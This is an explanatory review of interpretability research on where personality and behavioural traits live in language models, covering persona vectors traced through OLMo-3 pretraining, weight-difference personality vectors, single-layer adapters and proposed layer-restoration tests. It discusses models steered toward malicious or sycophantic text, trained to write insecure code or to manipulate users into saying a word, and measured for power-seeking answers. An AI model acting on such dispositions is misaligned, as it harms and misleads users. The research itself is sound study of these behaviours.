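Since weights change only during training, another approach is to watch when a trait appears. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* with OLMo-3 7B, whose developers released checkpoints, or copies of the model saved throughout pretraining. They looked for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour in 17 of these checkpoints, saved after 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens of text.

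A base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to play a role, so the researchers gave it text to continue. The text described a man called Alex as either malicious or kind, followed by an unfinished sentence about him finding a neighbour's lost wallet. Another language model scored the continuations, and the researchers kept only those that were coherent and in character. The vector was the difference in mean activations between the two kinds of continuation. For each trait, they steered every checkpoint at the same relative strength, so that changes in the norm of the residual stream during training would not distort the comparison. They steered at layer 16 for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness, and at layer 20 for humour.

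The method produced working vectors after about 0.22% of pretraining, or 13 billion tokens. The directions may have formed earlier, but the model's text before that point was too incoherent, or showed the traits too weakly, for the method to use. The evil vector had almost its full effect at about this point, while humour was still hard to steer at the end of pretraining. Random vectors of the same length and vectors built from shuffled labels had almost no effect.

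Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished instruct model, though later ones generally steered it more strongly. A vector added at layer 16 bypasses the layers below, so the weights above layer 16 must turn it into malicious text. Those weights evidently still responded to the early direction after trillions more tokens of training. This fits the earlier finding that the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B have similar trait vectors in their middle layers.

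The directions changed considerably during pretraining. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. That is far above the roughly 0.01 expected of random directions in a space this large, but it means that only about 9% of an early vector's squared length lies along the final direction. Malicious continuations also became more sadistic.

After pretraining, OLMo-3 learned first from example replies, then from preferences between replies, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The first stage made only impoliteness harder to steer, while evil and sycophancy became harder to steer at the preference stage. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on Apertus 8B, they found broadly similar results, except that evil vectors from before 13 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the instruct model.

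The researchers chose their layers in advance, based on earlier steering work, so the study shows when traits form during training but not at which depth. A sweep over layers at each checkpoint could show whether a direction becomes usable at layer 8 before layer 24, but it would still measure activations, not where the trait is stored.

### Subtracting one model's weights from another's

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, worked directly on weights. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on dialogues that showed the high or low end of one Big Five trait, with 10,000 dialogues for each end. They then subtracted the original weights $\theta_0$ from the trained weights $\theta_p$ and added the difference back at a chosen strength:

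$$\phi_p = \theta_p - \theta_0, \qquad \theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,\phi_p$$

Unlike a steering vector, $\phi_p$ has a number for every weight in the model, about eight billion in Llama. Llama's questionnaire scores had correlations above 0.9 with $\alpha$ as it went from 0.1 to 2. Agreeableness could be set anywhere from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale.

Reversing a trait worked less well. Subtracting the vector for high agreeableness lowered Llama's score from 4.24 to 2.60, as expected. Subtracting the vector for low agreeableness should have raised the score, and the paper says it did, but its table shows a drop to 3.60. The other four traits also ended up below their starting scores. The model's answers now included disclaimers that an AI has no feelings.

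All ten vectors also point partly the same way, with cosine similarities above 0.3. They probably share what the model learned about chatting in the style of the training dialogues. Removing one of these vectors therefore removes more than a trait, which would make it harder to use removal to find where the trait is stored.

Sun and colleagues also compared the original and trained versions of Llama layer by layer. On questionnaire items, the two models' activations became steadily less similar with depth, and for some traits similarity dropped more after layer 16. They think this suggests that deeper layers encode more trait-specific features.

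A simpler explanation is that changes accumulate in the residual stream. If training changed every layer by the same amount, the activations at layer 20 would reflect changes in 20 layers and those at layer 5 would reflect changes in only five, so the difference could grow with depth even if no layer stored more of the trait than any other. The size of the weight change in each layer would be more informative, but the paper's comparison by depth covers only activations.

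The two models' activations hardly differed on mathematics problems, although the difference between their weights was the same. The size of a difference in activations therefore depends on the text and doesn't directly measure what training changed.

Researchers have since trained adapters for both ends of each Big Five trait in six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4B to 32B parameters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that training adds to a model while leaving the original weights alone. The usual kind replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

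$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension is the adapter's rank, and a lower rank means fewer new weights.

Scaling, reversing and adding the adapters changed the traits roughly as intended. The fullest tests were on Llama 3.1 8B, where each adapter affected its own trait most but also affected others. Even a control adapter, trained to leave all five traits alone, changed how often the model wrongly apologised after a correct answer almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. The researchers compared adapters by joining the changes from all layers into one list of numbers, so the comparison doesn't show which layers mattered.

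A newer method recovers a trait's name from an adapter's weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) applied it to 30 models that had picked up traits from other models' outputs, even though those outputs never mentioned the traits. For each of 12,688 English words, the method measures how strongly the adapter writes in that word's direction at each layer, then sums the squared results over all layers. The trait's name ranked at or near the top for every model. Reporting each layer's contribution separately would make this a layer sweep of weights.

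### When one layer is enough

Behavioural self-awareness is a model's ability to describe habits it learned in training without being trained to describe them. For example, a model trained to choose risky gambles may answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, tested how small an adapter could produce this ability.

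A rank-1 adapter on one MLP matrix in one layer was enough. In a layer the size of Llama 3 8B's, such an adapter has 4,096 + 14,336 = 18,432 trainable numbers, while the matrix it modifies has about 59 million. The researchers compared it with a larger adapter covering every layer:

| Trained habit | Model | Best single layer | Relative depth | Self-aware answers, one layer | Self-aware answers, all layers |
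|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky options | Gemma 2 9B | 19 of 42 | 0.45 | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 6 of 64 | 0.09 | 85% | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 16 of 46 | 0.35 | 66% | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 16 of 46 | 0.35 | 56% | 68% |

The paper gives only the best layer in each case, so layer 6 of the Qwen model may have been barely better than layer 30. The depths also can't show an effect of model size, because each model learned a different task.

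Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, give a fuller curve for risk-taking in Gemma 3 12B. They trained a separate adapter at each layer they tested. Adapters at layers 20 to 30 worked about as well as training every layer, and the best was around layer 22, slightly below the middle. The best layer was 2 for describing a hidden arithmetic function and 15 for naming a hidden city.

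The adapter at layer 22 behaved like a steering vector: it pushed the residual stream along nearly the same line at every token examined, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. When the training had favoured safe choices, the direction promoted words such as "cautious" and "lowering".

Wang and colleagues propose that the base model already represents risk and can act on it, and that the adapter only pushes activations towards that representation. If so, the original weights of many layers produce the disposition, and the adapter activates it. This would also explain why the adapter works at a range of layers, since it can push activations at any point where later layers can still respond.

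Bozoukov and colleagues found no shared direction for self-awareness. In the 32B Qwen model, the directions for risky choices and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, and removing from one the part it shared with the other barely changed its effect. A model may not store this kind of self-awareness in a single place.

Training only early layers can give a model animal preferences. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that adapters in the first 14 of 28 layers produced stronger preferences than adapters in all 28, for each of five traits. In a test of different numbers of layers, adapters in the first eight produced the strongest preference for cats, at 47.6% compared with 30.2% for the first 14. Training more layers can therefore produce a weaker trait, and a disposition can affect what a model says without being installed in late layers.

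How the model acquired a trait may matter too. *A balloon effect* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found that in two small models, a prompted love of an animal behaved like a broad concept, while a trained one mostly made the model more likely to produce the start of the animal's name. The layers that store a trained trait may therefore be a poor guide to the prompted traits that most probes read.

### What would show that a layer stores a trait?

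An adapter experiment shows that a layer can hold a trait. To test whether it actually does, researchers would have to start with a model that acquired the trait when all its layers were trained, then undo the training one layer or band of layers at a time.

Let $T_0$ be the share of power-seeking answers before training, $T_1$ the share afterwards, and $T_{-\ell}$ the share once layer $\ell$ has its old weights back. The part of the change that depends on that layer is

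$$S_\ell = \frac{T_1 - T_{-\ell}}{T_1 - T_0}$$

If training raises power-seeking answers from 20% to 80%, and restoring layers 9 to 12 to the weights they had before this training brings them down to 35%, those layers account for 45 of the 60 points, or three-quarters of the increase. If restoring layers 21 to 24 brings them down only to 74%, those layers account for a tenth. These results would be good evidence of storage in layers 9 to 12, provided that the model's other abilities stayed the same and that undoing an equally large weight change elsewhere had much less effect.

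These shares need not add up to 1. If two layers each write a signal strong enough to produce the trait on its own, restoring either one changes nothing and both score 0. If one layer writes a signal that another has to pass on, both could score 1. Researchers would therefore also need to restore layers in combination, and to copy the trained weights of layers 9 to 12 into the original model to see whether the trait appears.

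Traits from pretraining are harder to test this way, because no earlier version of the model has the same abilities without the trait. Replacing one layer's weights in OLMo-3 with those from 0.22% of the way through pretraining would probably damage the model's language ability as well as its dispositions.

*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) reports a removal test on memory of users rather than traits. Deng trained an adapter for Qwen3 4B on the chat history of each of 50 invented users, then zeroed the part of each adapter that modifies the attention query matrices in layers 21 to 35. The model became 33 percentage points better at recognising that a fact was missing from the history, and 20 points worse at recalling facts that were there. Both changes could simply result from a weaker adapter, so the test needs a comparison that removes the same amount of adapter weight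 from lower layers. Deng left the removal test on Llama 3.1 8B for future work.

The closest experiment for traits compressed single layers of Qwen2.5 7B. Damaging the MLP of layer 18 reduced sycophancy about twice as much as it reduced the quiz score. This partly meets the test, but compression also disrupts how the layer processes signals from earlier layers, so the experiment can't show whether the layer stores sycophancy or only helps to express it.

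None of these experiments compares an 8B model with a 70B model. The Big Five adapters cover several sizes within a family, from 4B to 27B in Gemma 3, but without results for individual layers. The risk-taking sweep has results by layer, but only for one model.

Researchers could train the same rank-1 adapter at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B to see whether the best place to install a trait is at the same relative depth in both models. This would take 112 training runs for each trait. To find where each model stores a trait, they would also have to train all the layers together and then restore them band by band.
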